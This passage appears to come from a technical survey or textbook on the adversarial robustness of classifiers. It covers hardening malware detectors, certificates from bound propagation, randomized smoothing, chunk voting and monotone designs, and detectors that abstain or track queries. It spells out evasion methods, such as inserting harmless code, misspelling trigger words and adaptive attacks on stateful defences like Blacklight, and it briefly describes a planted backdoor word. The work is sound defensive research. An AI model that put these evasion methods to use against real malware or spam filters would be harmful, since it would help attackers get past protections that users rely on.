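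Within 20 queries per app, the attack got an average of 78.8% of malware past the detectors across 1,764 pairings of a substitute detector with a real one. In many pairings, the two differed in design, features or training period. When they had the same design and features, success rose to 96.6%, with an average of 3.6 queries. The best earlier attack reached 65.2% across all pairings.

Adding fragments at random under the same rules still succeeded 59.4% of the time, so much of the problem is that added harmless code easily misleads these detectors, even without a clever attacker. The success rates exclude malware that any of the detectors had missed before the attack.

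The researchers then hardened the detectors over 15 rounds. In each round, they trained a new attacker with full access to the current detector, added every evasive app it found to the training data, and retrained the detector. They did the same with an older, greedy attack that always adds whichever fragment lowers the score most. White-box attacks on the hardened detectors had these average success rates:

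| Attack used in training | Success of new attack | Success of greedy attack |
|---|---|---|
| New attack | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| Greedy attack | 62.4% | 35.6% |

Training on the greedy attack's results left the detectors vulnerable, even though both attacks used the same code fragments. McFadden and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the training examples. The greedy attack kept returning to a few fragments, while the learning attack tried many combinations. One detector hardened with the learning attack did worse than the average, with the greedy attack still succeeding against it 51% of the time.

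Hardening the detectors with the new attack lowered their average F1 score from 80.4 to 74.8 out of 100 in the first month of testing. One detector lost 18 points and another gained slightly. Over three years, the hardened detectors scored slightly higher on average than the originals (29.5 against 26.7), but both scores are poor because Android apps had changed so much since training.

### Why robustness often fails to carry over

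The low success rates depended on the attacker using code fragments that the detectors had seen in training. McFadden and colleagues repeated the hardening with only half of the fragments. An attacker limited to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time. When the attacker could use all the fragments, the success rate rose to 91.3%.

This can happen because the min-max formula penalises errors inside A(x) but puts no direct limit on errors outside it. Training can even make the classifier depend more on features that are fixed in A(x). In the toy filter, the training step reduced the effect of office words but raised the weight of prize words from 2 to 2.2. A spammer who misspells "winner", so that the filter no longer counts it, now lowers the score by more than before.

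Image classifiers have the same problem when the size of a change is measured differently. One network on RobustBench has 55.5% robust accuracy when the attacker may change every pixel by up to 8/255. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) attacked that network by changing only 20 pixels, each by any amount, and its robust accuracy fell below 10% against the strongest attacks. These attacks can turn a black pixel white, which is a much larger change than training allowed. Networks trained against few-pixel changes do much better. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025), they kept between 61% and 66% robust accuracy with 20 changed pixels, although against a different set of attacks.

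Robustness carries over to some new alterations. Zimmerli and colleagues trained networks on images covered with geometric masks, and the networks were then robust to masks of other shapes, sizes and angles, but not to masks in new colours. An owner can't know in advance which new alterations a classifier will be robust to, so it makes sense to reserve some realistic edits for testing.

One response is to train on a larger set of allowed edits. The set should include combinations, because resistance to each edit separately is not enough. The retrained toy filter scores the prize spam 1.5 if the spammer adds three office words and 1.4 if the spammer misspells one prize word, so it flags both versions. If the spammer does both, the score falls to −0.7 and the message passes. But each addition to the set makes the search harder and may further reduce ordinary accuracy.

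Defenders can also repeat the hardening as attackers and ordinary inputs change. When McFadden and colleagues updated hardened detectors every month with newly labelled apps but no new altered ones, the three-year F1 score rose from 29.5 to 47.9, but the white-box attack's success rate rose from 0.1% to 19.4%. Adding newly altered malware to each update gave an F1 score of 49.0 and kept the attack's success rate at 0.6%. These low success rates are for attackers that learned their methods before the updates and did not adapt. An attacker trained against the updated detector would probably do better, as the new attack did in the hardening experiment, where its success rate reached 9.9%.

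Some failures require changing the features, because more training can't fix them. If the spammer misspells one of the two prize words, the toy filter counts one prize word, one link and no office words. The harmless school raffle notice has the same counts, so the filter must classify both messages the same way, whatever its weights. A feature that recognises misspelled prize words could separate them.

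## Proving that a prediction cannot be changed

When an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. A certificate rules this out for a particular input by proving that the prediction is the same for every input in a stated set around it. For example, suppose a spammer may add up to two office words to the prize spam. This can lower its score in the toy filter only from 3 to 1, so the filter still flags every message in the allowed set.

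This certificate covers one message and one allowed set. It doesn't cover a third office word, which brings the score down to 0, or a different spam message that starts with a score of 2 and needs only two words to get through.

A certificate also doesn't show that the prediction is right. The short spam scores −2, and adding office words only lowers its score, so one can prove that the filter will keep passing it. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and can certify for a given size of change. Certified accuracy is a lower limit on robust accuracy, and accuracy under an attack is an upper limit. If the two are far apart, the attack or the proof method is too weak.

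### Following bounds through a network

The toy filter is easy to certify because its score is a weighted sum. A neural network calculates its score in layers, and bound propagation works out the lowest and highest value that each neuron can take, one layer at a time.

Suppose a small network has two neurons, and a is the number of office words added to the prize spam:

h₁ = max(0, 4 − a)

h₂ = max(0, 3 − a)

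score = 2h₁ − h₂ − 2

| Office words added | h₁ | h₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Bounds for 0 to 2 | 2 to 4 | 1 to 3 | −1 to 5 |

The network gives the same scores as the toy filter, so adding two words can't make it classify the spam as legitimate. But the lower bound is −1, which is too low for a certificate, because it combines the lowest h₁, which occurs with two added words, with the highest h₂, which occurs with none. For up to one added word, the lower bound is 2 × 3 − 3 − 2 = 1, and the method produces a certificate.

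Methods like this never certify a prediction that an attacker could change, but they may fail to certify one that is safe. Exact methods avoid such failures by working through the possible combinations of which neurons output zero and which output a positive number. The number of combinations can double with every neuron, so 50 neurons can produce about 10^15.

Simple bounds take little computation, since the method carries two numbers per neuron instead of one, but they tend to get looser with each layer. According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), exact methods had not got beyond networks with about 100,000 neuron outputs, and reached that size only if the training had restricted what the network could learn. Conservative methods handled larger networks, but none had worked on one good enough for ImageNet. One of the strongest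 methods trained its networks to have tight bounds, which pushed many of their weights to zero and left them less able to fit the data.

These limits date from 2019. Bound propagation still has the advantage that the owner can choose a separate range for each feature, such as zero to two extra office words and no change to the links.

### Randomized smoothing

In randomized smoothing, the owner makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, and has the network classify them. The most common answer becomes the prediction of a new, smoothed classifier. The method doesn't analyse the inside of the network.

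The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ, and affects every feature independently. Suppose the winning answer gets at least a share p of all possible noisy copies, and p is more than half. In a two-class problem, no change to the input with an l2 length below

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so that 0.99 becomes about 2.33. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16.

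The noisy copies form a cloud centred on the input, and an attacker who alters the input moves the whole cloud. Cohen and colleagues found that, of all the networks that give the winning answer to a share p of the cloud, the easiest to fool has a flat boundary at right angles to the direction the cloud moves. This boundary lies σ × Φ⁻¹(p) from the centre, so the attacker has to move the cloud that far before half of it is on the wrong side.

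The toy filter has a flat boundary, so R equals the smallest l2 change that gets the spam past the filter. With σ = 0.5, and treating the word counts as continuous, the filter flags about 94.6% of noisy copies of the prize spam, which gives R = 0.5 × 1.60 = 0.80.

Nobody can test every possible noisy copy, so the owner has to estimate p. Cohen and colleagues do this as follows:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most common answer.
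2. Classify 100,000 new copies and count how many get that answer.
3. Calculate a lower bound on the true share, with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above one half, use it as p in the formula. Otherwise, abstain.

If 99,100 of the 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound is about 0.99. If all of them agree, the bound is about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 1.9 with σ = 0.5. With only 100 copies, even a unanimous vote gives a lower bound of 0.933 and a radius of 0.75. A test with few copies can therefore certify a prediction only against small changes, however stable the classifier is.

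*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls randomized smoothing the strongest certification method of its time and says its main weakness is that it is slow. Certifying one ImageNet photograph with it took 110 seconds on a single graphics card, so 1,000 photographs would have taken about 31 hours.

A prediction without a certificate needs fewer copies. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of photographs, compared with 1% with 10,000 copies. An attacker can also cause abstentions, because a change slightly smaller than R can bring the vote close to a tie. If a mail system delivers every message on which its filter abstains, a spammer can get a message through without going beyond the certified radius.

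More noise allows larger radii but makes the inputs harder to classify. The next table gives the results on ImageNet, using the best noise level for each radius.

| l2 radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images | Noise level σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 37% | 57% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 19% | 57% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 12% | 44% | 1 |

A radius of 1 permits changing one pixel by 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. The usual test for adversarial training on ImageNet permits much larger changes. It allows each of a photograph's roughly 150,000 values to change by 4/255, and changing all of them by that amount moves the photograph an l2 distance of about 6.1, twice the largest radius in the table. The certified figures therefore cannot be compared with the robust accuracy figures for adversarially trained models.

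*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later work that obtained larger radii by combining smoothing with adversarial training. It also cites several negative results suggesting that a trade-off between accuracy and robustness is unavoidable in smoothed classifiers.

Cohen and colleagues proved that R can't be increased if p is all one knows about the network. Gaussian noise then certifies exactly the inputs within l2 distance R. To certify predictions against another kind of change, the owner needs a different kind of noise or more information about the classifier.

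### Voting over pieces of a file

Gaussian noise makes little sense for a program's bytes, because their values are codes, not quantities. One alternative deletes bytes at random and takes a vote over the classifier's predictions on the shortened copies. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (Gibert, Le and colleagues, 2024), this method certified 91% of files correctly against edits of up to 128 bytes, but attackers usually change thousands.

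Their own method removes the randomness. It cuts a file into consecutive chunks, classifies each one separately and takes a majority vote, with ties counting as malicious. There are few enough chunks to classify them all, so the certificate doesn't depend on a statistical estimate.

Suppose an attacker overwrites one continuous stretch of p bytes in a file with chunks of z bytes. The number of chunks this can affect is at most

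Δ = ⌈p/z⌉ + 1

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The extra 1 is there because the stretch may start in the middle of a chunk. Each affected chunk can take a vote from the malicious side and give it to the benign side, which reduces the lead by 2. The file therefore stays flagged if the malicious votes lead by at least 2Δ.

Inserted content adds new votes without changing the existing ones, so a lead of Δ is enough. For this to hold when content is inserted in the middle of a file, the method first pads each section to a whole number of chunks. Otherwise, an insertion would shift all the later bytes and change the contents of every later chunk.

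For example, a file of 51,200 bytes has 100 chunks of 512 bytes. If 80 chunks look malicious and 20 look benign, the lead is 60, and the certificate covers one overwritten stretch of up to 14,848 bytes or one insertion of up to 30,208 bytes.

Gibert and colleagues tested the method on about 77,000 Windows programs of up to one megabyte. The next table shows certified accuracy with 512-byte chunks for MalConv, a network that reads raw bytes.

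| Size of change, relative to the file | Overwritten | Inserted |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| 20% | 88.2% | 93.7% |
| 30% | 80.5% | 91.6% |
| 40% | 62.5% | 88.5% |
| 50% | 0% | 85.6% |
| 90% | not tested | 43.1% |
| 100% | not tested | 0% |

Certified accuracy falls to zero because an attacker who doubles the size of a file can match even a unanimous vote. Adding that much harmless content to a small program isn't difficult, so an owner who relies on this certificate should check how large a file the system accepts.

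Voting lowered accuracy on unaltered files from 97.0% to 96.1% for MalConv and from 98.7% to 96.2% for another network. When the researchers combined several kinds of insertion on 500 malicious files, the ordinary MalConv detected 33.0% and the voting version 85.2%. Certificates covered 81.6% of the files, so no attack within the same limits could have brought the voting version's detection rate below that figure.

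A later benchmark, *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026), was less favourable. The researchers trained 30 Windows malware detectors on the same data and attacked them with changes ranging from a few bytes to several megabytes. Their robustness score summarises the detection rate over all these sizes, with 1 as the best result.

| Network | Ordinary version | Vote over chunks | Vote over random deletions |
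|---|---|---|---|
| BBDNN | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| MalConv | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| NGramConv | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| AvastStyleConv | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

Voting helped the two weakest networks and harmed the two strongest. Ponte and colleagues suggest that the attacks inserted so much content from harmless programs that most of the votes were for "harmless". This doesn't contradict the certificates, which don't cover insertions of that size. The ordinary BBDNN may have done well partly because it reads only the first 100 kilobytes of a file, and much of the inserted content therefore had no effect on it.

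The voting versions are probably less robust than this comparison suggests, because the researchers tested them only with transfer attacks. Attacking them directly would have taken too much computing power. The researchers also couldn't calculate certified accuracy for the random-deletion versions, because it needs about 4,000 altered copies of each file. The most robust detector overall, a set of decision trees using expert-designed features, scored 0.80 and had no certificate.

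### Monotone classifiers

Chunk voting fails once the attacker adds enough harmless content. A monotone classifier has no such limit, because its harm score can never fall when someone adds content to the input. The toy filter becomes monotone if its owner drops the office-word feature:

score = 2 × (prize words) + 3 × (links) − 4

The prize spam now scores 3 however many words the spammer adds. The certificate takes no computation and applies to every flagged message.

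However, the filter can no longer use office words as evidence that a message is genuine. A message from a colleague with one prize word, one link and four office words used to score 2 + 3 − 4 − 4 = −3. It now scores 1, and the filter wrongly flags it. A higher threshold would let the message through, but it would also let through any spam with one prize word and one link.

Removing the office-word feature also helps the rival shop that wants the newsletter blocked. The newsletter has one link and two office words, so it used to score −3. Adding one prize word raised it only to −1, and the filter still passed it. Without the feature, the newsletter starts at −1 and one prize word raises it to 1, so the filter blocks it. A monotone filter therefore protects against one kind of false negative but can make it easier for an attacker to force false alarms.

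A neural network can lose the guarantee if negative weights are banned only in its last layer, because added content can still lower the values that reach that layer. It can also lose the guarantee if it compares separate outputs for "harmful" and "harmless", because added content can then raise the harmless output. Gibert and colleagues describe a supposedly monotone version of MalConv, released for a contest, as faulty because its training used a function that makes this kind of comparison.

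### Making monotone detection less expensive

*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) presents MalSets, a monotone detector for Android malware. MalSets uses multiple-instance learning, which treats an input as a collection of items and labels the input harmful if at least one item is harmful. Here the items are text strings taken from an app, such as the permissions it requests and the system functions it calls.

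MalSets works in four steps:

1. A general language tool turns each string into a list of 3,072 numbers.
2. A small neural network turns each list into 200 values, none below zero.
3. For each of the 200 positions, the detector keeps only the highest value that any string produced.
4. It multiplies the 200 maximums by weights that can't be negative and adds them up to get the harm score.

If one string gives (5, 1) and another gives (2, 3), the maximums are (5, 3). Adding a harmless string with values (1, 2) does not change them, and no added string can lower either number. The network in step 2 can therefore have negative weights without breaking the guarantee, which gives it more freedom to learn than a network with no negative weights anywhere.

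The language tool also helps with another limitation of monotone detectors, which can't flag a malicious app without also flagging every harmless app that contains all the same strings. Most Android detectors use only a fixed list of strings chosen during training, often 10,000 of them, which makes many apps look alike. With such a list, 32% of the malware couldn't be flagged without also flagging a harmless app, compared with 3% when the detector could use every string.

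Herzog and colleagues used the same 224,965 apps as McFadden and colleagues, all from Google Play. They trained each detector on apps from 2021, updated it every month with 400 newly labelled apps, and reported results for July 2022 to December 2024. The simulated attacker had full knowledge of the detector and could add up to 100 code fragments from harmless apps. The F1 scores are out of 100.

| Detector | F1 without attack | F1 under attack | Detected malware that then evaded |
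|---|---|---|---|
| Older neural network | 37.5 | 0.0 | 100% |
| Same network, monotone | 13.1 | 13.1 | 0% |
| Decision trees | 38.1 | 0.0 | 100% |
| Same trees, monotone | 23.9 | 23.9 | 0% |
| New design without the monotone limit | 48.1 | 2.3 | 96.5% |
| MalSets | 38.4 | 38.4 | 0% |

The zeros in the last column follow from the mathematics, so the attacks mainly test whether the researchers implemented the detectors correctly. The F1 scores are more informative. Requiring monotonicity lowers the new design's score by 9.7 points, or 20%, compared with 37% for the decision trees and 65% for the older network.

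Reading every string accounts for less than half of the improvement over older monotone detectors. A version of the new design with the usual list of 10,000 strings scored 36.9. Another version, with a fixed list of 100,000 strings and no language tool, scored 40.5, slightly more than MalSets, but its confidence scores predicted its mistakes less reliably.

MalSets' advantage over a detector that isn't monotone also depends on how the owner responds to attacks. When altered malware was included in the monthly updates, the new design without the monotone limit recovered to an F1 score of 36.7, or 30.3 if the attacker also avoided the apps that analysts were likely to label. An owner who can label attacks quickly may reasonably prefer the version without the limit, since it does much better when nobody is attacking. MalSets is safer if evasive malware might go unnoticed for months.

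All these figures are for attacks that add content. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can also remove or disguise parts of an app, but their threat model excludes this. In the monotone toy filter, a spammer can lower the prize spam's score from 3 to 1 by misspelling one prize word, and to −1 by misspelling both.

### A 2026 study of Windows malware

In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) tried to certify a detector against malware that rewrites its own code. Their detector describes each Windows program by 2,381 features, in groups of about 50. At detection time, it makes 50 copies of this description, and in each copy it sets some groups to zero and adds Gaussian noise to some of the remaining features. It then classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. It calculates a lower bound p on the winning share and reports a certified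 radius of σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

This is the formula that Cohen and colleagues proved for Gaussian noise on every feature. It doesn't hold for a method that leaves most features unchanged in most copies. For example, suppose a detector flags a program if a certain feature is above 0.5, and a malicious program has a value of 0.51 for that feature. Giri and colleagues describe training settings that set 20% of the groups to zero and add noise, with σ = 0.3, to 10% of the remaining features. Under these settings, the feature is unchanged in 72% of copies, zero in 20% and noisy in 8%. The detector flags about 76% of the copies, so with enough copies the formula gives a radius of about 0.21. But lowering the feature by only 0.02 makes the detector pass nearly all the copies. The reported radii are therefore not valid certificates, although the voting may still help in practice.

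The experiments don't provide much evidence of that either. Giri and colleagues rewrote malicious programs with PyMetaEngine, a tool that changes a program's code but keeps its behaviour. They then measured how much of the malware each detector caught:

| Test | Ordinary detector | Voting detector |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten programs | 99.80% | 99.86% |
| Rewritten, with noise in 10% of feature groups | 94.77% | 99.86% |
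| Rewritten, with noise in 20% of feature groups | 91.92% | 99.78% |
| Rewritten, with noise in 40% of feature groups | 84.14% | 99.60% |

The rewriting alone hardly affected the ordinary detector, so the defence had almost nothing to improve. Differences appeared only after the researchers added random noise directly to the features. The altered features may not correspond to any real program, and random noise is a poor substitute for an attack.

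### Does a feature radius cover real rewrites?

Even a valid radius may be too small to cover any edit an attacker can make. The prize spam has a certified l2 radius of 0.80, but adding or removing a single word moves it a distance of 1, so the certificate doesn't cover any real message except the original.

A larger radius wouldn't solve the problem. To cover three added office words, the radius would have to be at least 3. That radius would also cover a message with no prize words, no links and no office words, which lies √5 (about 2.24) from the prize spam. The filter should pass that message, so no good filter could have a certificate with that radius.

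The scale of the features matters too. If one of a program's features is its size in bytes, adding a single byte moves the program by 1. With σ = 0.3 and 50 copies, the formula that Giri and colleagues use can't give a radius above about 0.3, even when the vote is unanimous.

They report that most rewritten programs kept over 99% cosine similarity to the originals, meaning their feature vectors pointed in nearly the same direction. This doesn't show that the programs were within the radius, because two vectors with a Euclidean length of 1,000 and 99% cosine similarity are about 141 apart.

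To show that a feature radius covers real rewrites, the owner has to list the permitted edits and prove a limit on how far they can move the features, alone or in combination. Measuring a sample of rewritten programs can show that the radius is too small but can't prove that it is large enough.

Choosing a certificate that is already stated in terms of edits is usually easier. Chunk voting covers changes up to a limited number of bytes, and a monotone detector covers any addition. But real edits may still not fit these categories. For example, adding a section to a Windows program also changes the table that lists its sections, so the proof has to count the chunk containing that table as altered.

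Scattered edits are a bigger problem for chunk voting. In the earlier example with 100 chunks and a lead of 60, the certificate covered one overwritten stretch of 14,848 bytes, but it doesn't cover 16 separate four-byte edits. Each edit might cross the border between two chunks, so together they could affect 32 chunks and reduce the lead by 64. A tool that rewrites instructions throughout a program would make many more than 16 edits.

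### What every certificate leaves out

Certified accuracy is measured on test inputs, but attackers choose what to send. Even if 90% of test spam has a certificate, a spammer can run a campaign using only the kind of message that lacks one.

The owner can also calculate a certificate for each input as it arrives, but an attacker may already have altered the input. Suppose a smoothed classifier passes a file and certifies it with radius 1. If an attacker altered the file by a distance of less than 1, the classifier would also have passed the original. The attack therefore did not change the prediction, but the file may still be malware that the classifier would have missed anyway.

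A proof about a classifier also assumes that the rest of the system works as described. It doesn't cover a mistake in the program that extracts the features, or a separate rule that sends some files to a different scanner. A certificate from randomized smoothing applies only if the deployed system takes the vote with the same noise level. Even then, at 99.9% confidence, up to one in 1,000 certification attempts can be expected to give a false guarantee.

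A certificate also does not show that nobody tampered with the training. Suppose someone has planted the "marzipan" backdoor in the original toy filter. Adding that word gets the prize spam through, but the certificate for two office words remains valid because "marzipan" is not in the allowed set.

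## Rejecting inputs, watching queries and guarding the running model

Adversarial training changes a classifier's weights, and most certificates need a special design or a vote over many copies of each input. An owner who bought a finished model may be unable to do either. The owner can still add checks around the classifier to refuse suspicious inputs, limit what attackers learn from queries, send unusual inputs to a person, or confirm that nobody has altered the running model.

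### Detectors that can abstain

A system that detects altered inputs can decline to classify them, which is sometimes better than classifying them correctly. Miller, Wang and Kesidis point out in *When Not to Classify* (2017) that if an attacker supplied an image and only the attacker receives the answer, labelling it correctly helps nobody else. If someone has altered a medical scan, taking a new one is safer than diagnosing from the altered one.

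Their detector assumes that a picture of a cat, altered so that a network calls it a dog, still produces some cat-like values inside the network. It works as follows:

1. Before deployment, run the training images through the network, record the values in an inner layer, and fit a statistical model of the normal values for each class.
2. When a new image arrives, take the network's answer, such as "dog".
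3. Find the other class whose normal values best match the image's inner values, such as "cat".
4. Calculate the relative probabilities of dog and cat from the statistical models (P) and from the network's output (Q).
5. If P and Q disagree by more than a set threshold, reject the image. Otherwise, return "dog".

The disagreement is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D = P(dog) × log[P(dog)/Q(dog)] + P(cat) × log[P(cat)/Q(cat)]

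Suppose the network outputs 95% dog and 5% cat. For a real dog, the inner values might give 90% and 10%, so D is about 0.02. For the altered cat, they might give 30% and 70%, so D is about 1.5. A threshold of 0.5 would separate the two.

The best version of the detector uses three layers. On CIFAR-10, it rejected 81% of images altered with the Carlini-Wagner attack and 12% of ordinary images. The attacker in this test did not know about the detector.

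A false positive rate of 12% is high when attacks are rare. Among 10,000 ordinary images and 10 altered ones, the detector would reject about 1,200 ordinary images and 8 altered ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 rejected images would be altered. Some false alarms are useful, though, because they catch the classifier's mistakes. At this threshold, the detector rejected 19% of the unaltered images that the classifier misclassified.

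The owner also has to decide what to do with rejected inputs. Delivering them lets a spammer's messages through, as it does with a smoothed classifier's abstentions. Blocking them lets the rival shop stop a newsletter by making it look altered. Having a person review them avoids both problems only if that person can keep up with the volume.

### Why many early detectors failed

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers. An attacker who knew how each detector worked could defeat all ten. Six were much less effective than their designers believed even when the attacker did not know about them. One of these detected 99% of images altered by simple attacks but only 81% of those altered by the stronger Carlini-Wagner attack, with 28% false positives.

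An attacker who knows about a detector looks for an input that gets past both the detector and the classifier. Suppose the toy spam filter's owner adds a detector that rejects any message containing a prize word and three or more office words. It blocks the prize spam with three office words. But if the spammer misspells one prize word and adds one office word, the score is 2 + 3 − 1 − 4 = 0, and the message passes both checks.

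Carlini and Wagner did the same with gradients by treating "altered" as an extra class with the score

G(altered) = (d(x) + 1) × (highest score of any ordinary class)

where d(x) is positive when the detector rejects the input. "Altered" then wins whenever the detector would reject the image. An ordinary attack that makes "dog" the winning class therefore fools the classifier and the detector together.

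The next table shows results for four of the detectors. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, and the size of a change is its l2 distance.

| What the detector used | Attacker unaware of the detector | Attacker who knew the detector |
|---|---|---|
| An extra "altered" class, MNIST | 98.5% detected | All attacks succeeded, with changes 10% larger than without a detector |
| Values in an inner layer, CIFAR-10 | 81% detected, 28% false positives | Attack succeeded with changes 34% larger |
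| Likelihood of the last inner layer's values, MNIST | Detector worked | Attack succeeded with changes 86% larger |
| Disagreement between randomised runs, CIFAR-10 | 95% detected | Attack succeeded with changes about five times larger |

Even the changes five times larger were invisible to people.

Some detectors relied on incidental features of the dataset. One checked an image's least important components and worked well on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the digits' blank borders, which the attacks had marked slightly. An attacker could avoid this by leaving the borders unchanged, and on CIFAR-10 the detector found no difference between altered and ordinary images. The likelihood detector also failed on CIFAR-10, where 80% of altered images scored as more normal than the originals.

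The detector based on randomised runs was the hardest to defeat. It ran the network 30 times on each image with random parts switched off, and rejected the image if the answers varied too much. The first attack designed against it failed, because the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. Carlini and Wagner then attacked the average of several fixed versions of the network and succeeded 98% of the time.

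Keeping the detector's weights secret may not help much. In one MNIST test, an attacker who trained a substitute on a separate half of the data succeeded 98% of the time, with changes only 4% larger than against an undefended network. The detector in *Spatial-Frequency Discriminability for Revealing Adversarial Perturbations* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2023) is designed to make substitutes less useful by using a secret key to choose which of many image features it examines. An owner can replace a leaked key by retraining the detector, but should also test whether attacks developed against other keys work on the deployed detector.

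### What a robust detector would imply

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that detecting an altered input and classifying it correctly are closely related tasks.

A detector is robust on an input x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. Given such a detector, one can build a classifier that never abstains and is robust at distance ε/2:

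1. Run the detector on the input. If it returns a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the input, search for any point within ε/2 that it does not reject, and use that point's label.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2. The search must find a point that the detector accepts, because x itself is accepted and lies within ε/2 of the altered input. Any point the search finds is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x, where the detector never returns a wrong label, so the classifier's answer is right. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect four errors can correct two.

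Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects any input within ε/2 of a point that the classifier labels differently.

Neither construction is practical for a neural network, because no efficient method can do the search exactly. The theorem therefore does not show that a detector's claimed results are false. But the constructed classifier needs no more training data than the detector, and Tramèr argues that a shortage of data, rather than of computing power, has limited robust classifiers. Even a slow classifier would be a breakthrough if it had record robustness.

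Tramèr used this to check the claims for 14 detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any then known. The next table gives some examples, and its last two rows show the claims that were not suspicious.

| Data set and detector's limit ε | Claimed robust accuracy with rejection | Best classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l2 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
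| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 2/255 | at least 30% | 55% |

The first row describes the detector by Miller and colleagues. In their white-box test, at most about 25% of attempts got past both the classifier and the detector, which they took as a sign that the combination is hard to defeat. Their attack changed one pixel value at a time by a fixed step and kept each change that helped. Tramèr's comparison suggests that a better search would succeed much more often.

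Certified results fit the theorem closely. One classifier had 39% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for perturbations of 4/255, so the theorem implies that a detector can reach 39% at 8/255. The best certified detector that Tramèr cites reached 37%.

An owner can use the same check with newer figures. A detector with 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 would imply a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255. The best classifier on the leaderboard reaches 73.71% at 8/255, so a claim to have such a detector would need unusually strong evidence.

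The theorem requires a true distance, which is the same in both directions and obeys the triangle inequality. It therefore doesn't directly cover stickers placed on an image, or an attacker who can add content to a file but not remove any.

### Watching for repeated probing

Black-box search usually involves submitting many similar inputs. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed detecting this pattern instead of judging each input separately. Such defences are called stateful because they keep a record of earlier queries.

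The system reduces each incoming query to a short description and compares it with the stored descriptions of earlier queries. If the query is too similar to an earlier one, the system refuses to answer or bans the account. Otherwise, the classifier answers as usual.

The 2019 design kept a separate record for each account, so an attacker could evade detection by opening more accounts. A later defence called Blacklight uses one record for all users. It divides an image into overlapping segments, converts them into short codes and rejects an image that shares too many codes with an earlier one. Blacklight clears its record once a day, but its designers estimated that an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years to complete an attack.

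Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, confirmed that Blacklight stopped six standard attacks completely. They then adapted the attacks to learn from its rejections. An attacker first submits copies of an input with different amounts of random change to find how different a query must be to avoid rejection. The attack then searches in steps of about that size and replaces any query that Blacklight still rejects with a new random one.

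The next table gives some of the strongest results, with 100 inputs per test. PIHA is another defence for images, and IIoT-SDA protects a malware classifier.

| Defence and data | Attacker sees | Success of standard attack | Success of adapted attack | Average queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, CIFAR-10 | Scores | 0% | 99% | 1,540 |
| Blacklight, ImageNet | Scores | 0% | 100% | 10,551 |
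| PIHA, ImageNet | Labels | 0% | 100% | 1,892 |
| IIoT-SDA, malware | Labels | 0% | 100% | 675 |

One adapted label-only attack on Blacklight did less well, succeeding on only half of the ImageNet photographs and needing 27,620 queries on average. Feng and colleagues estimate that the extra queries would cost an attacker between $1 and $18 at the prices of online services. They also changed the defences' settings, but the attacks' success rates stayed high.

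The malware result is less convincing evidence about real attacks. The researchers arranged each program's bytes as a grid and changed the values within a distance limit, which doesn't guarantee that the program still works. The defence also wasn't strong, since one standard attack already succeeded against it 91% of the time.

Making the similarity check stricter would catch more attacks but also flag more ordinary users. A shop may send almost the same newsletter to 5,000 subscribers, and a mail filter that treated near-copies as probing would reject most of the copies. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives still images from a security camera as another example of harmless near-copies. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives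 upper limits on how many attacks a broad class of such defences can detect, given their trade-off between detection and false positives.

*Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) attributes both the false alarms and the successful adaptive attacks to comparing queries one pair at a time. Another approach flags accounts that submit many inputs close to the classifier's threshold, where label-only searches make many of their queries. But by the time an account is flagged, the attacker may already be close to an input that fools the classifier.

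Stateful defences can't detect attackers practising on a substitute model, because the owner never sees those queries. Their main use is to make direct probing slower and more expensive. The adapted attacks in the table needed hundreds or thousands of queries, so a firm limit of 100 would have stopped many of them if attackers couldn't get around it with extra accounts.

### Altering the scores

A score-based attacker changes the input slightly and checks whether the gap between the top two classes has narrowed. The owner can interfere with this by returning slightly wrong probabilities. Many earlier defences added random noise, but an attacker can remove much of it by repeating a query and averaging the answers.

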